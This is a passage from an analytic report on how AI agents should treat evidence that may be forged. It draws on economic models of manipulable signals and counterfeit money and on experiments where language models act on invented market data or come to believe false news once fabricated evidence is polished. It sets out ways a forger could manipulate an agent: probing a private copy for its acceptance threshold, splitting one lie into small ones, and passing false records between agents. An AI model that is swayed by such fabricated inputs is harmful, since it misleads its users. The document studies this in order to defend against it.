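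The slope rule also penalizes genuine sources that look rough. Suppose three small laboratories issue certificates with 30, 60 and 90 units of polish, and polish costs the laboratories as much as it costs the forger. With a step at 20, the agent accepts all three. With a slope of 0.01, it accepts them 30, 60 and 90 percent of the time, so it rejects 40 percent of genuine certificates on average.

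Whether the slope is worth its false rejections depends on the base rate of forgery. In the earlier example, a false rejection loses $500 and a false acceptance loses $10,000. If 5 percent of certificates are forged, every forgery passes the step at 20, and the average loss is $500 per certificate. With a slope just under 0.01, forgers don't bother to polish their fakes, the crude fakes fail, and the average loss is about $190, all from false rejections. If fewer than about 2 percent of certificates were forged, the step would have the lower average loss.

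Accepting certificates at random creates another problem, because a forger may be able to try again. If the acceptance curve starts at 5 percent instead of zero, a forger who submits 50 crude certificates under different names has a 92 percent chance of at least one acceptance. The marginal cost in the rule must therefore be that of the cheapest way to raise the chance of success, which may be another attempt rather than a better fake.

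### When forgery becomes cheap

Suppose generative AI cuts the cost of polish from $10 to 10 cents a unit. The forger can now pass the step at 20 for $2. A certificate with 100 units costs $10, so if 100 is the top of the scale, no step will deter forgers. The steepest safe slope falls to 0.0001 per unit, so the acceptance curve must be almost flat in polish, with a perfect-looking certificate at most one percentage point more likely to be accepted than a crude one.

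The agent then has to give more weight to features that are still expensive to fake. These might include a reply from the laboratory at a number the agent found independently, a long trading history, or a digital signature that only the laboratory can produce. If a feature would cost $600 to fake, its presence can raise the chance of acceptance by up to 60 percentage points without making the fake profitable. The chance of acceptance can therefore jump safely where the cost of forgery, as a share of the prize, jumps by at least as much. The agent should count a shared cost only once, such as the cost of stealing an email account that lets the forger fake both a confirmation and an inspection report.

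*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied what happened to written job applications when language models made them easy to produce. Its data from the website Freelancer.com covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each application addressed the job it was for. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, raising this score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. The scores also predicted how much time workers had spent on their applications and whether they would complete the job.

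After language models spread, employers gave much less weight to tailored applications, and the scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time. Employers were in effect responding less steeply to polish, as the slope rule recommends, but only after polish had stopped being a useful signal.

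Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of this loss alone by fitting a model of the market to the earlier data and then removing the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when employers had to choose mainly on price. The total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent.

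Most of these applicants weren't forging anything, but the results suggest a difficulty with moving weight to other features. A feature that is hard to fake helps only if it also gives information about what the agent needs to know, and workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3 percent of the variation in estimated ability.

### The best test when suppliers can cheat

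*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) derives the best test for a buyer who must approve or reject a product. Its main example is car emissions, where manufacturers installed software that reduced emissions only during testing. The same model fits a factory that tests sample valves from a supplier. Let s be the margin by which a valve exceeds the safety requirement, so a valve with negative s is unsafe. The buyer gains s from approving a valve and nothing from rejecting it, while the supplier gains 1 from any approval. The supplier can secretly make a valve with margin s test like one with margin t, at a cost that grows with the distance between s and t.

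The buyer publishes the test in advance. The best test sets its standard above the true requirement and gives every valve that tests at or above that standard the same top chance of approval, p. A valve that tests below the standard gets a chance of p minus the cost of faking the rest of the way to the standard, or zero if that is negative. This follows the slope rule, since the gain from faking a result up to the standard never exceeds the cost.

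In one of the paper's examples, margins are spread evenly between −3 and 2, and the cost of faking upward is γ(t − s)/(1 + t − s), where γ scales the cost. The table gives the results for the three values of γ that Perez-Richet and Skreta plot, along with results calculated from their formula for a much lower value.

| | γ = 2 | γ = 1.3 | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (true requirement is 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
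| Safe valves approved | 100% | 100% | 80% | 8% |
| Valves with margin −0.5 approved | 0% | 7% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Valves with margin −1.5 approved | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0.2% |

When γ is 2, a supplier will pay to fake a distance of up to 1. If the standard were zero, suppliers of valves with margins between −1 and 0 would cheat and pass. Raising the standard to 1 makes the distance too great for the supplier of any unsafe valve to fake. Suppliers of safe valves with margins between 0 and 1 then doctor their results to reach the standard, which helps the buyer. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and prove that every optimal test relies on it. It can be expensive for suppliers of safe valves, because a supplier whose valve only just meets the requirement must spend the full value of approval to pass. A plain step at 1, which always rejects results below 1 and always approves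 those above it, gives the buyer the same perfect result.

When γ is 1.3, even requiring a margin of 2, the top of the scale, doesn't deter a supplier whose valves have a true margin of −0.5. Faking a margin of 2 costs that supplier 0.93, which is less than the value of certain approval. The test therefore approves 7 percent of such valves when their margin is reported truthfully, which removes the supplier's reason to cheat. Otherwise, the supplier would fake the margin and the buyer would accept all of these valves.

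When γ is 1, a top approval chance of 100 percent would attract even the worst valves, those with margins below −2. Lowering it to 80 percent keeps them out but also rejects one safe valve in five. The reduction doesn't hurt the buyer on the remaining valves, because margins between −2 and 2 average zero. As γ falls toward zero, the test approves almost nothing. The buyer then does as well by rejecting every valve untested, because the average margin is negative.

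These results assume that the buyer knows the cost of faking and the spread of true margins, and that faking doesn't change the valve. They also assume that one large fake costs no more than two smaller ones that cover the same distance, and that faking up to the top of the scale costs more than faking down to the bottom. The assumption that the cost grows with distance fails for a forger who can produce any document for the same small price.

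The buyer can do better by detecting how much a supplier falsifies. Perez-Richet and Skreta add a middle grade that earns approval only while the supplier isn't faking results for unsafe valves, so a supplier who starts faking them loses the approvals this grade would have brought. In a version with only two levels of quality, the best test of this kind gives the buyer at least half the benefit of knowing the truth, even when faking is free. That test uses a continuous range of grades, but three grades gave at least 80 percent of its value in the paper's calculations. The analysis assumes that the buyer detects the amount of falsification perfectly.

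### Why the agent has to commit to a weaker response

Some decisions vary by degrees, such as a search ranking or the size of an order. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied how strongly such a decision should depend on data that people can manipulate. They wrote the data as

x = η + mβg

where η is the true quality, β is the weight the decision maker gives the data, g is the sender's skill at gaming, and m is how easy the data are to manipulate. The decision maker chooses βx plus a constant, and wants the result to be as close as possible to η.

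In their numerical example, quality and gaming skill are unrelated and each have a variance of 1, and m is also 1. Someone who ignores manipulation uses a weight of 1 and gets an average squared error of 1, no better than ignoring the data. Someone who keeps re-estimating the weight as senders adapt settles at 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit to the existing data, but reduces gaming and so makes the data more informative. If manipulation took a hundredth of the effort, like the polish in the earlier example, the best weight would fall to about 0.04.

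Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on the features that are easiest to manipulate. A credit score might rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history than on how much credit the borrower is using now. In their model, gaming does harm because people differ in how well they do it. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, a decision maker could subtract that amount. Their result can reverse if gaming skill is itself valuable, as when the ability to study for a test predicts success at college.

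A weaker response is hard to maintain. At a weight of 0.59, the data become reliable enough that a fresh estimate would recommend 0.74, and a decision maker who followed it would bring the gaming back. Braverman and Garg found the same problem with randomized acceptance. In one of their examples, half of the applicants are unqualified but can pass as qualified at a cost of half the prize. Any sharp rule is right only 50 percent of the time. Accepting people who look unqualified half the time removes their reason to cheat and raises accuracy to 75 percent. But once nobody cheats, the decision maker could reach 100 percent by switching to a sharp rule, which would give applicants a reason to cheat again. Braverman and Garg proved that every randomized rule that beats the best sharp one has this weakness. They add that the law may require equal treatment of identical applicants, and that one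 decision maker among many has little reason to keep randomizing for the good of the market.

An AI agent that judges each certificate on its merits will, by default, switch from distrust to trust at a threshold. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to a sharp threshold, so a more capable agent may give forgers a clearer target. A forger who can run the same model privately could find the threshold before submitting anything. An operator could enforce a flatter response in the software around the agent, but only if nobody later retunes that response to fit the honest-looking data it produces.

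Braverman and Garg suggest adding noise to the data as an alternative, because it is easier to withhold information than to promise not to use it. In some of their examples, a sharp rule applied to noisy data was more accurate than any sharp rule applied to exact data. An operator might strip the logos and layout from a certificate before the agent reads it, so that a forger would gain nothing by polishing them. However, these models hold the buyer's scrutiny fixed, while a real buyer can look harder when more is at stake.

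## Counterfeit money: how checking effort follows the stakes

People tend to check a $100 note more carefully than a $5 note, and forgers put more work into faking the $100 note. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) models how these two choices affect each other and compares the results with US records of about 14 million fake notes.

### Forgers choose quality and the public chooses effort

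In the model, forgers decide whether to enter the business and how good to make their fakes. Anyone offered a note decides how much effort to spend examining it. The chance v of spotting a fake rises with effort and falls with the fake's quality q. If fakes become twice as good, people need twice the effort to catch the same share of them. Nobody mistakes a genuine note for a fake.

In the simplest version, which has no police seizures, a forger who makes n notes with a face value of D expects a profit of

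nD(1 − v) − c(q) − L

where c(q) is the cost of producing that quality and L is the expected legal penalty. New forgers enter whenever this is positive, so competition drives it to zero.

A recipient loses the value of a note only if it is fake, the recipient misses it, and the next person to examine it catches it. If f is the share of notes that are fake and w is the chance that the next person catches a fake, the recipient wants to minimize

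effort + f(1 − v)wD

The table shows one of Quercioli and Smith's examples, calculated from their formulas. A forger makes two notes and expects a $10 penalty. Quality and effort are scaled to equal 1 for a $10 note.

| Note | Quality of fakes | Checking effort | Chance of spotting a fake | Share of notes that are fake, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 16% | 21% |
| $10 | 1 | 1 | 47% | 89% |
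| $20 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 70% | 95% |
| $50 | 1.6 | 9.1 | 84% | 59% |
| $100 | 1.8 | 12.4 | 89% | 37% |
| $500 | 2.5 | 19.5 | 93% | 11% |

Counterfeits of higher-value notes are better made because passing one earns the forger more. If better printing raises the chance of passing by one percentage point, the forger gains an average of 10 cents per $10 note and $1 per $100 note.

Checking has to rise faster than quality, or forgery would become too profitable. In the example, a fake $10 note passes 53 percent of the time. If a fake $100 note passed as often, the forger would take in $106 and spend about $22 on printing and the expected penalty. More forgers would enter, and people would check harder until only 11 percent of the fakes passed. If quality were fixed, the chance of passing would have to fall in proportion to the note's value, to about 5 percent. It falls less than that because forgers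 spend more on better fakes and have to recover the cost.

Counterfeiting disappears at $5, because two fake $5 notes would only just cover the penalty even if both passed. Slightly above $5, forgers break even only if people hardly check, which happens only if fakes are rare.

Fakes also become rare at very high values, for a different reason. In equilibrium, the share of fakes is just large enough to make checking worthwhile. When a fake would lose someone $500, even a small risk of receiving one is enough to make them check. Fakes of higher-value notes are better made and take more effort to detect, but their quality rises so much more slowly than the value of the note that the share of fakes falls toward zero.

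### How well the US data fit

Anyone in the United States who finds a counterfeit note must hand it to the Secret Service, which supplied most of Quercioli and Smith's data. For 1995 to 2004, the data cover 5,594,062 seized notes, which the authorities confiscated before circulation, and 8,541,972 passed notes, which had already circulated. The notes range from $1 to $100. Totals for 2005 to 2007 and older published figures extend the series.

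As the model predicts, a smaller share of the more valuable fakes reached circulation, but the share fell much less than in proportion to the note's value. The ratio of all fakes to passed fakes less than doubled between the $5 and $100 notes. More valuable fakes also appear to be better made. Cheap digital printing accounted for 81 percent of passed $5 fakes on average, but only 43 percent of passed $100 fakes.

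The predicted fall in the rate of passed fakes at the highest denominations is harder to find. From 1990 to 2007, the average number of passed fakes per million notes in circulation was about 2 for the $1 note, 19 for the $5, 71 for the $10, 72 for the $20, 50 for the $50 and 81 for the $100. Quercioli and Smith found the fall only in euro data from 2002 to 2013, where the rate for the €500 note was less than a tenth of that for the €200 note.

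Counterfeiting changed sharply when forging became cheaper. Digital printing produced 25 percent of passed $5 fakes in 1995 and 85 percent in 1998. The share of all fakes that reached circulation rose from about 10 percent between 1970 and 1985 to about 80 percent between 2000 and 2007. Conversely, when Canada introduced multicolored notes in the 1970s, which were hard to print and easy to check, the rate of passed fakes temporarily fell by 93 to 99 percent.

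Quercioli and Smith designed their theory to explain most of these patterns, so the fit isn't an independent test. They also inferred people's effort instead of measuring it. More persuasive evidence comes from the fakes that nobody caught before they reached the Federal Reserve. In the three years with data, the share of passed fakes that got that far fell steadily from the $1 note to the $50 note. Low-value fakes are the crudest and should be the easiest to catch, so people probably weren't checking for them. The share rose again at $100, which Quercioli and Smith suggest may be because banks often miss the best fakes.

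By one estimate, someone who accepted $100 notes without checking them would lose an average of about a quarter of a cent per note.

### Recent counterfeits by denomination

The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) reports that the euro area's central banks withdrew 444,000 fakes in 2025, or 14 per million genuine notes. The table breaks these down by denomination, using each note's share of circulation from Il Sole 24 Ore's *The 50 euro banknote accounts for almost half of all banknotes*. The sterling rates come from counts in the Bank of England's *Banknote statistics*, and the Australian rates from the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Detected Australian counterfeits by denomination*.

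| Face value | Euro, fakes per million notes, 2025 | Sterling, 2025 | Australian dollar, year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 12 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 24 | 65 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 15 | 15 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 8 | no such note | 11.3 |
| 200 | 17 | no such note | no such note |
| 500 | 16 | no such note | no such note |

In all three currencies, the counterfeit rate rises from the 5 to the 20, as predicted. Above the 20, it falls for sterling, keeps climbing for the Australian dollar, and falls and then rises again for the euro. The €500 note is now about as likely to be fake as the €200 note, so the sharp fall that Quercioli and Smith found no longer appears. Adjusting for how often notes change hands would probably make the fit worse. They predict the risk per transaction, and people tend to hold large notes as savings, so each fake found represents fewer transactions.

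The ranking also changes over time. In mid-2015, the Australian rate was 61 per million for the $50 note and 12 for the $100. In 2021, the British rate was about 95 for the £50 note and 40 for the £20. A note's value can't explain such reversals. They may depend more on the note's design and on who is forging it. The Bank of England attributes the decline in counterfeiting since 2019 to causes including polymer notes, the withdrawal of paper ones and police action.

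The Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation* reports that the number of fake €100 notes in Germany rose by 61 percent in the first half of 2026, while the number of fakes of every other denomination fell. The share of very simple fakes rose slightly. Some of these have "movie money" or "prop copy" printed on them, so they can pass only when the recipient barely looks.

### Passing fakes on and relying on the police

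A fake note costs its holder nothing if the next person accepts it. Suppose one $100 note in 1,000 is fake. If the next person catches 80 percent of fakes, accepting a note unexamined costs 8 cents on average. If the next person catches only 10 percent, it costs 1 cent. A glance that takes 2 cents' worth of time and catches every fake is therefore worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. Each person has less reason to check when others check less. Quercioli and Smith called this a "hot potato" game in *Counterfeit $$$* (2006), an earlier version of the theory, and pointed out that each person's checking hurts the others because it leaves someone else holding the fake.

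Banks limit this effect because they check notes whether or not the public does. According to the Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes*, routine sorting by the cash industry catches the vast majority of fakes, often after a single use, and the Bank doesn't reimburse whoever paid them in. So a shop that deposits its takings every evening has a reason to check notes even if none of its customers do.

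Law enforcement can reduce private checking by making it less necessary. If the expected penalty in the example doubles to $20, forgers of $50 notes need to pass more of their fakes to break even. The share of fakes in circulation falls by 16 percent, and people respond by cutting their checking effort by 31 percent. Their chance of spotting a fake falls from 84 to 75 percent. Quercioli and Smith proved that a higher penalty always reduces both counterfeiting and checking in their model, so the drop in checking offsets only part of the benefit. More policing also reduces the public's chance of spotting a fake.

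### When the threat alone does damage

Nosal and Wallace (2004), in *A Model of (the Threat of) Counterfeiting*, asked whether the possibility of forgery could stop people from using money at all. In their model, buyers and sellers meet at random, and sellers recognize a fake only some of the time. A buyer with a genuine note can offer to take slightly fewer goods in return for a chance of keeping the note. A buyer with a fake would gain nothing from this offer, because fakes become worthless after one trade, so the offer shows that the note is genuine. Nosal and Wallace proved that this rules out any equilibrium with counterfeiting. Money circulates without fakes if forging is expensive enough, but nobody accepts money if forging is cheap.

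Li and Rocheteau (2008), in *On the Threat of Counterfeiting*, disagreed that cheap forgery would destroy money. They argued that Nosal and Wallace had given sellers too little credit for drawing conclusions from a buyer's offer. A seller who receives an offer too small to repay the cost of forging a note should conclude that the note is genuine. Money therefore keeps some value, but buyers have to limit their purchases so that

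(chance of finding a seller) × (benefit from the purchase) ≤ cost of forging a note

As forging becomes cheaper, this limit tightens and money loses value, even though nobody counterfeits it. If the benefit grows with the square root of the amount bought, halving the cost of forgery cuts the largest safe purchase to a quarter of its former size. Li and Rocheteau also showed that counterfeiting can occur in equilibrium if some fakes survive to be spent again.

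Canada had almost 500 fakes per million notes in 2004, so counterfeiting there was more than a threat. *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange* (Fung and Shao, 2011), a Bank of Canada working paper, explains this with a model in which sellers post their terms in advance, so honest buyers can't use their offers to prove that their money is genuine. Forgers choose the quality of their fakes, as in Quercioli and Smith's model, but sellers choose only whether to pay for a way of verifying notes. A seller known not to verify would attract only buyers with the crudest fakes, so every seller who trades pays for verification.

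When checking becomes more expensive, Quercioli and Smith predict more counterfeiting because people check less well, while Fung and Shao predict less because sellers stay out of the market unless a larger share of buyers have genuine money. The predictions differ because Quercioli and Smith keep the number of transactions fixed. In one version of Fung and Shao's model, making notes harder to forge even increases counterfeiting. They recommend combining several measures instead of relying on one.

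### From banknotes to data

Applying these results to AI agents is an argument by analogy. These economists studied money, and their models don't show how an agent behaves.

The choice of how hard to look seems to apply to agents too, since they can check some records more thoroughly than others. If forgers respond to this as counterfeiters do, the best forgeries should appear where getting one accepted is worth most, and crude ones should survive in records that nobody thinks worth examining. An operator could also adapt Li and Rocheteau's limit on purchases by capping an agent's orders at a size too small to make forgery profitable. Finding no forgeries afterward wouldn't show that the cap was unnecessary.

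Agents also pass unchecked records along. One agent might summarize a supplier's certificate for another that places the order, and each might leave the checking to the other. An undetected fake banknote still buys goods, but a valve with a false pressure rating can burst even if nobody discovers the forgery. The factory using the valve therefore has more reason to check than someone holding a banknote, although the agent best placed to check may not bear the loss. An operator could correct this by auditing some records and tracing errors back to the agent that accepted them. Catching a false record also does less good than catching a fake note, because copies of the record may remain in other databases.

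A banknote has its value printed on it, so the forger and the person checking it both know the stakes. With a document, the stakes are often unclear when an agent first reads it. A forger could get an agent to accept a false company address for a newsletter, where a mistake hardly matters, and rely on another agent to use it for a payment later. A forger could also avoid close checking by splitting one large lie into several small ones.

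The cost of forging data may be far lower too. In the earlier example, cutting the printing cost at every level of quality to a tenth would raise quality, checking effort and the share of fakes by 58 percent each. People would be as likely to spot a fake as before, but only because they checked harder. The penalty matters more for small transactions. If it fell from $10 to $1, the lowest value worth forging would fall from $5 to 50 cents. Passing counterfeit notes in Britain carries a sentence of up to ten years, while someone who posts false data anonymously from another country may risk only having it rejected.

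Quercioli and Smith could ignore false rejections because genuine notes of the same design look alike. But genuine certificates vary, so an agent that checks more closely may also find more innocent flaws. The people in their model also can't refuse a whole denomination, whereas an agent can reject a supplier outright when the stakes are too high to rely on an imperfect check.

Finally, the model relies on people wanting to avoid losing their own money. An agent doesn't bear the loss from a bad certificate, and the small models that Yamin and colleagues tested often misapplied the penalties in their instructions. An agent may therefore check a valuable record no more carefully than a trivial one unless its training or surrounding software makes it.

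## Experiments that vary the amount and polish of the evidence

The theories above describe how an agent should respond to data that may be forged. To find out how language models actually respond, researchers gradually increase the amount or quality of the evidence while holding everything else fixed.

### Market questions with no answer

Aggarwal tested twelve models on questions that nobody can answer in advance. In the main set of 40 cases, the model played an analyst whose client wanted to know whether an asset would close higher in ten trading days. The model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline and tell the client the outcome was unpredictable. The search tool couldn't return anything about the future, so declining was the right choice. Aggarwal picked dates after every model's training data ended, so no model could remember the outcome, and balanced the cases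 so a guess would be right half the time.

The models committed to an answer 6.5 percent of the time when they saw only the question. Adding the current price and an earlier one raised this to 14.8 percent. A full panel of technical indicators, which are statistics that traders calculate from past prices and volumes, raised it to 54.0 percent. When the panel belonged to a different asset, with the dates changed to match, the models committed only 3.5 percent of the time. A professional layout therefore did not raise the rate when one detail, the asset, was visibly wrong.

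Most of these commitments were close to 50 percent. Counting only answers at least 15 points away from 50 percent lowers the figure for the full panel from 54.0 to 7.5 percent. An answer of "55 percent" does a client less harm than one of "90 percent". Still, the answers had an average squared error of 0.281, slightly worse than the 0.250 from answering "50 percent" every time. The models agreed on any one case about 90 percent of the time, so the poor score may come from a few unlucky market moves rather than hundreds of separate mistakes.

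### What happened when the numbers were invented

For 24 pairs of asset and date, Aggarwal then changed the numbers but kept the format. The replacement numbers came from the same asset on an earlier date and were consistent with one another.

| What the panel showed | Share of decisions that were commitments |
|---|---|
| Thin panel: price, recent change and two indicators, all genuine | 24.5% |
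| Full panel, all genuine | 37.6% |
| Full panel, six indicators invented | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every number invented | 36.8% |

The fully invented panel produced 0.8 percentage points less commitment than the genuine one, with a 90 percent interval from 4.5 points less to 2.7 points more. On average, then, agents committed about as often with invented numbers as with real ones. The thin panel's 24.5 percent isn't the rate of commitment without evidence, because that panel still contained some market data.

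This experiment can't measure sensitivity, the ability to tell forged data from genuine. A model had no way of detecting the invented numbers, because they were plausible, consistent and attached to the right asset. Even a perfect examiner would have accepted both panels equally often. The genuine numbers were also almost useless for predicting the future price, so replacing them removed no useful information. The experiment therefore tests whether models act on irrelevant data. A safety certificate is different, because only a genuine one is good evidence that a valve is safe.

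Aggarwal did rule out the possibility that the models couldn't read the panels. In a related experiment, the same twelve models answered questions that a panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a given value. They made one mistake in 859 answers.

### A dial or many switches

The best evidence here against trust changing in a step comes from a smaller experiment. Aggarwal showed seven models 16 cryptocurrency cases with different numbers of indicators, which gave 112 decisions for each number of indicators.

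| Indicators shown | Commitments out of 112 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.0 to 3.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 5.4% | 2.5 to 11.2% |
| 4 | 36 | 32.1% | 24.2 to 41.3% |
| 7 | 56 | 50.0% | 40.9 to 59.1% |

Aggarwal calls this "a dial, not a switch". The rate rose through intermediate values, by about 3 points per indicator up to two indicators, 13 from two to four, and 6 from four to seven. The curve may have begun to flatten, but the intervals are wide, and nobody knows whether each indicator adds the same amount of apparent evidence. The experiment also shows how much the choice of levels matters, because the main study's rise in commitment from 14.8 to 54.0 percent between two neighboring levels could have been mistaken for a jump.

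These averages obscure enormous differences between models. The fabrication test, unlike the density test, came with results for each model.

| Model | Thin panel | Full, genuine | Full, six indicators invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 63% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 46% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 13% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 4 to 17% | 4 to 17% |
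| Two OpenAI models, Gemma | 88 to 100% | 88 to 100% | 88 to 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.7-plus, two Grok models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The full panel raised the average by 13 points, and three Anthropic models accounted for about 10 of them. Seven models barely changed because they always committed or never did. The zero commitment rates may be unreliable, since three-quarters of Qwen3.7-plus's replies were unreadable and Aggarwal counted them as non-commitments.

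The three Anthropic models committed 11 percentage points more often when six indicators were invented than when all were genuine, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 18 points. When every number was invented, they committed 40.3 percent of the time, exactly as often as with the genuine panel. Aggarwal leaves open whether the 11-point difference has anything to do with forgery.

The smooth slope in the density test could hide jumps by individual models, as averages can. The totals rule out the simplest kind of jump, in which each model switches from never committing to always committing. Each model saw 16 cases, so such switches would produce only multiples of 16. The totals of 6, 36 and 56 are not multiples of 16, so at each of those levels at least one model must have committed on some cases and not on others.

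Models could still jump within individual cases. A model might need only two indicators to commit when they all point the same way, and seven when they conflict. Suppose that, of the 112 pairings of a model with a case, 6 switched between zero and two indicators, 30 between two and four, 20 between four and seven, and 56 never did. Every pairing would then show either one abrupt switch or no change, and the average would match Aggarwal's results exactly. Random variation in each model's choices could also produce those results. Each model judged each case only once at each level, so the data can't distinguish these explanations. Repeating every pairing 20 times at each level would make it possible to tell them apart.

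A model's place in the table can also change with the questions. On a second set of questions about cryptocurrency, sports and weather, Claude Haiku 4.5 never committed at the highest level of evidence and Claude Opus 4.8 committed 86 percent of the time, which reverses their order. An acceptance curve measured on one kind of question may be a poor predictor of a model's behavior on another.

### Small changes in stated belief

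In the main study, commitment rose by 48 points, meaning that the models more often gave a client their probability as an answer. But the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50 percent grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. The outcomes were close to coin flips, so a probability near 50 percent was about right.

Two details weaken the contrast. The prompt asked for a probability only when a model chose to answer, so the averages at the two ends probably cover different sets of decisions. In the density test, Aggarwal also asked the models to rate their predictive edge, which is another report of their own confidence. That rating rose with the number of indicators, from 2.0 to 3.1, 9.2 and 14.1, even though the probabilities hardly moved.

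A sound decision rule with a sharp threshold can also turn a small change in belief into a large change in action. But here the threshold was the problem, because no amount of past price data justified answering.

### Polishing false news stories

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured belief instead of choice, and varied the quality of the evidence as well as its amount. The study used 4,800 false claims based on real news articles. Some were overt falsehoods, some mixed true and false details, and some distorted the original story only subtly. Six language models rated how far they believed each claim, from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). One, Qwen-turbo, did so both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models saw each claim alone, then with three fabricated pieces of evidence, and then with the same pieces after up to five rounds of revision.

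These are the average scores for the subtle distortions.

| Model | No evidence | Unrevised | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.81 | 3.91 | 3.97 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.15 | 3.36 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| Qwen-turbo with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 3.71 | 3.96 | 4.05 | 4.09 |
| Qwen-turbo without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 3.30 | 3.36 | 3.42 |
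| Average of all seven versions | 2.13 | 2.12 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.76 | 3.81 |

These results look much more like a step than a gradual increase in trust. Crude, unrevised evidence had no effect on average, and it made GPT-5 more skeptical than no evidence did, which is sensible if a true claim would normally have better support. The first revision raised the average score by 1.38 points, and the next four together added only 0.30. If we count a score of 4 or 5 as acceptance, GPT-5 accepted 5 percent of the subtle distortions with no evidence, 1 percent with unrevised evidence, 61 percent after one round of revision and 74 percent after three.

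But one round of revision can improve the evidence more than another. The unrevised pieces were short comments like those people post on social media, and the first revision turned many of them into something closer to a news report. Their average length rose from 23 to 42 words in that round, then to only 52 over the next four. The first increase in belief was about 18 times as large as the later ones per round, but only about 2.5 times as large per added word. Length is a poor measure of quality, and nothing shows that it caused the change in belief. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the apparent jump comes from how unevenly the evidence improved.

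Acceptance rose more gradually with the plausibility of the claim. After one round of revision, GPT-5 accepted 23 percent of the overt falsehoods, 49 percent of the mixed claims and 61 percent of the subtle distortions. After three rounds, it accepted 37, 64 and 74 percent.

Like Aggarwal's results, these are averages over many cases, so they don't show whether GPT-5's belief in any single claim changed suddenly. The standard deviation of its scores for the subtle distortions rose from 0.56 with the unrevised evidence to 1.15 after the first revision, which means GPT-5 came to believe some of these claims and went on doubting others.

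Qwen-turbo's response was steeper when it reasoned. Its average score rose by 1.56 points at the first revision with reasoning and by 0.85 without it. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give more weight to whether a story is internally consistent than to whether it agrees with what they already know. This result comes from only one model, though, and a steeper response would be welcome if it tracked genuine evidence equally well.

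Wan and colleagues repeated the test with 250 real examples of misinformation from 16 existing collections. Averaged over four models, the score was 1.74 with no evidence, 2.06 with unrevised evidence, 2.96 after one round of revision and 3.22 after five. Here even the unrevised evidence had some effect. The first revision accounted for about 60 percent of the total rise, compared with about 80 percent for the subtle distortions, so the rise was less concentrated in a single step for real misinformation.

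They also varied the number of pieces of evidence. A single piece from the third round of revision raised GPT-5's average score by 85 percent, and each further piece added less. All three together raised it by about 120 percent, so if the two figures cover the same claims, the first piece accounted for roughly 70 percent of the increase. We would want diminishing gains from an agent that suspected one author of writing all three. But the gains could equally have diminished because of the scale, since a model that already gives a claim 4 out of 5 has little room to go higher.

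### Whether the models should have known better

The models in this experiment couldn't search, and many of the claims concerned events they knew nothing about. A careful person in that position would also become more confident after reading several credible reports. Wan and colleagues asked two misinformation experts to rate 200 of the fabricated pieces without looking anything up, and the experts judged 89.5 percent of them credible. The results for overt falsehoods are harder to excuse, because the models knew enough to reject those and almost always did until they saw the evidence.

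The experiment also included no true claims, so a model that had become more trusting of everything (a lenient criterion) would score the same as one that had lost its ability to tell true from false (low sensitivity). Separating the two faults would require scores for true claims with evidence of similar quality.

Changes in belief didn't always lead to changes in action. Wan and colleagues wrote 800 questions asking for practical advice, all based on cases in which the fabricated evidence had reversed GPT-5's verdict. GPT-5's advice changed in 29 percent of them. Some of the questions may have had the same sensible answer whether or not the claim was true. Even so, GPT-5's beliefs changed more than its advice, whereas Aggarwal's experiment found much larger changes in action than in stated belief.

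### One document as a large dose

Several experiments vary the number of fabricated or misleading documents, and the first one tends to produce nearly all of the effect. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents received ten search results for a false claim. They accepted the claim 88.1 percent of the time when one of the ten was fabricated and at least 98.0 percent of the time when five or more were. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports a rise from 0 to 54.7 percent with one misleading document and little change with more.

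On a chart, these results would look like a step between zero and one document. But one document is a lot of evidence, since it can contain a claim, reasons for believing it and an apparent source. An agent that knows little about a subject may be right to change its mind after reading a single credible report. Without measurements between zero and one document, we can't tell whether the agents' trust would have risen gradually if the document had improved one detail at a time. Aggarwal's density test did something similar by dividing a single panel into its indicators, and the average rose gradually.

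Counting documents is more informative when researchers also track individual answers. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which people disagree, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and real web documents on both sides. Four models answered each question from memory and then saw documents that contradicted their answers. Between 63 and 68 percent of the answers flipped, depending on the model.

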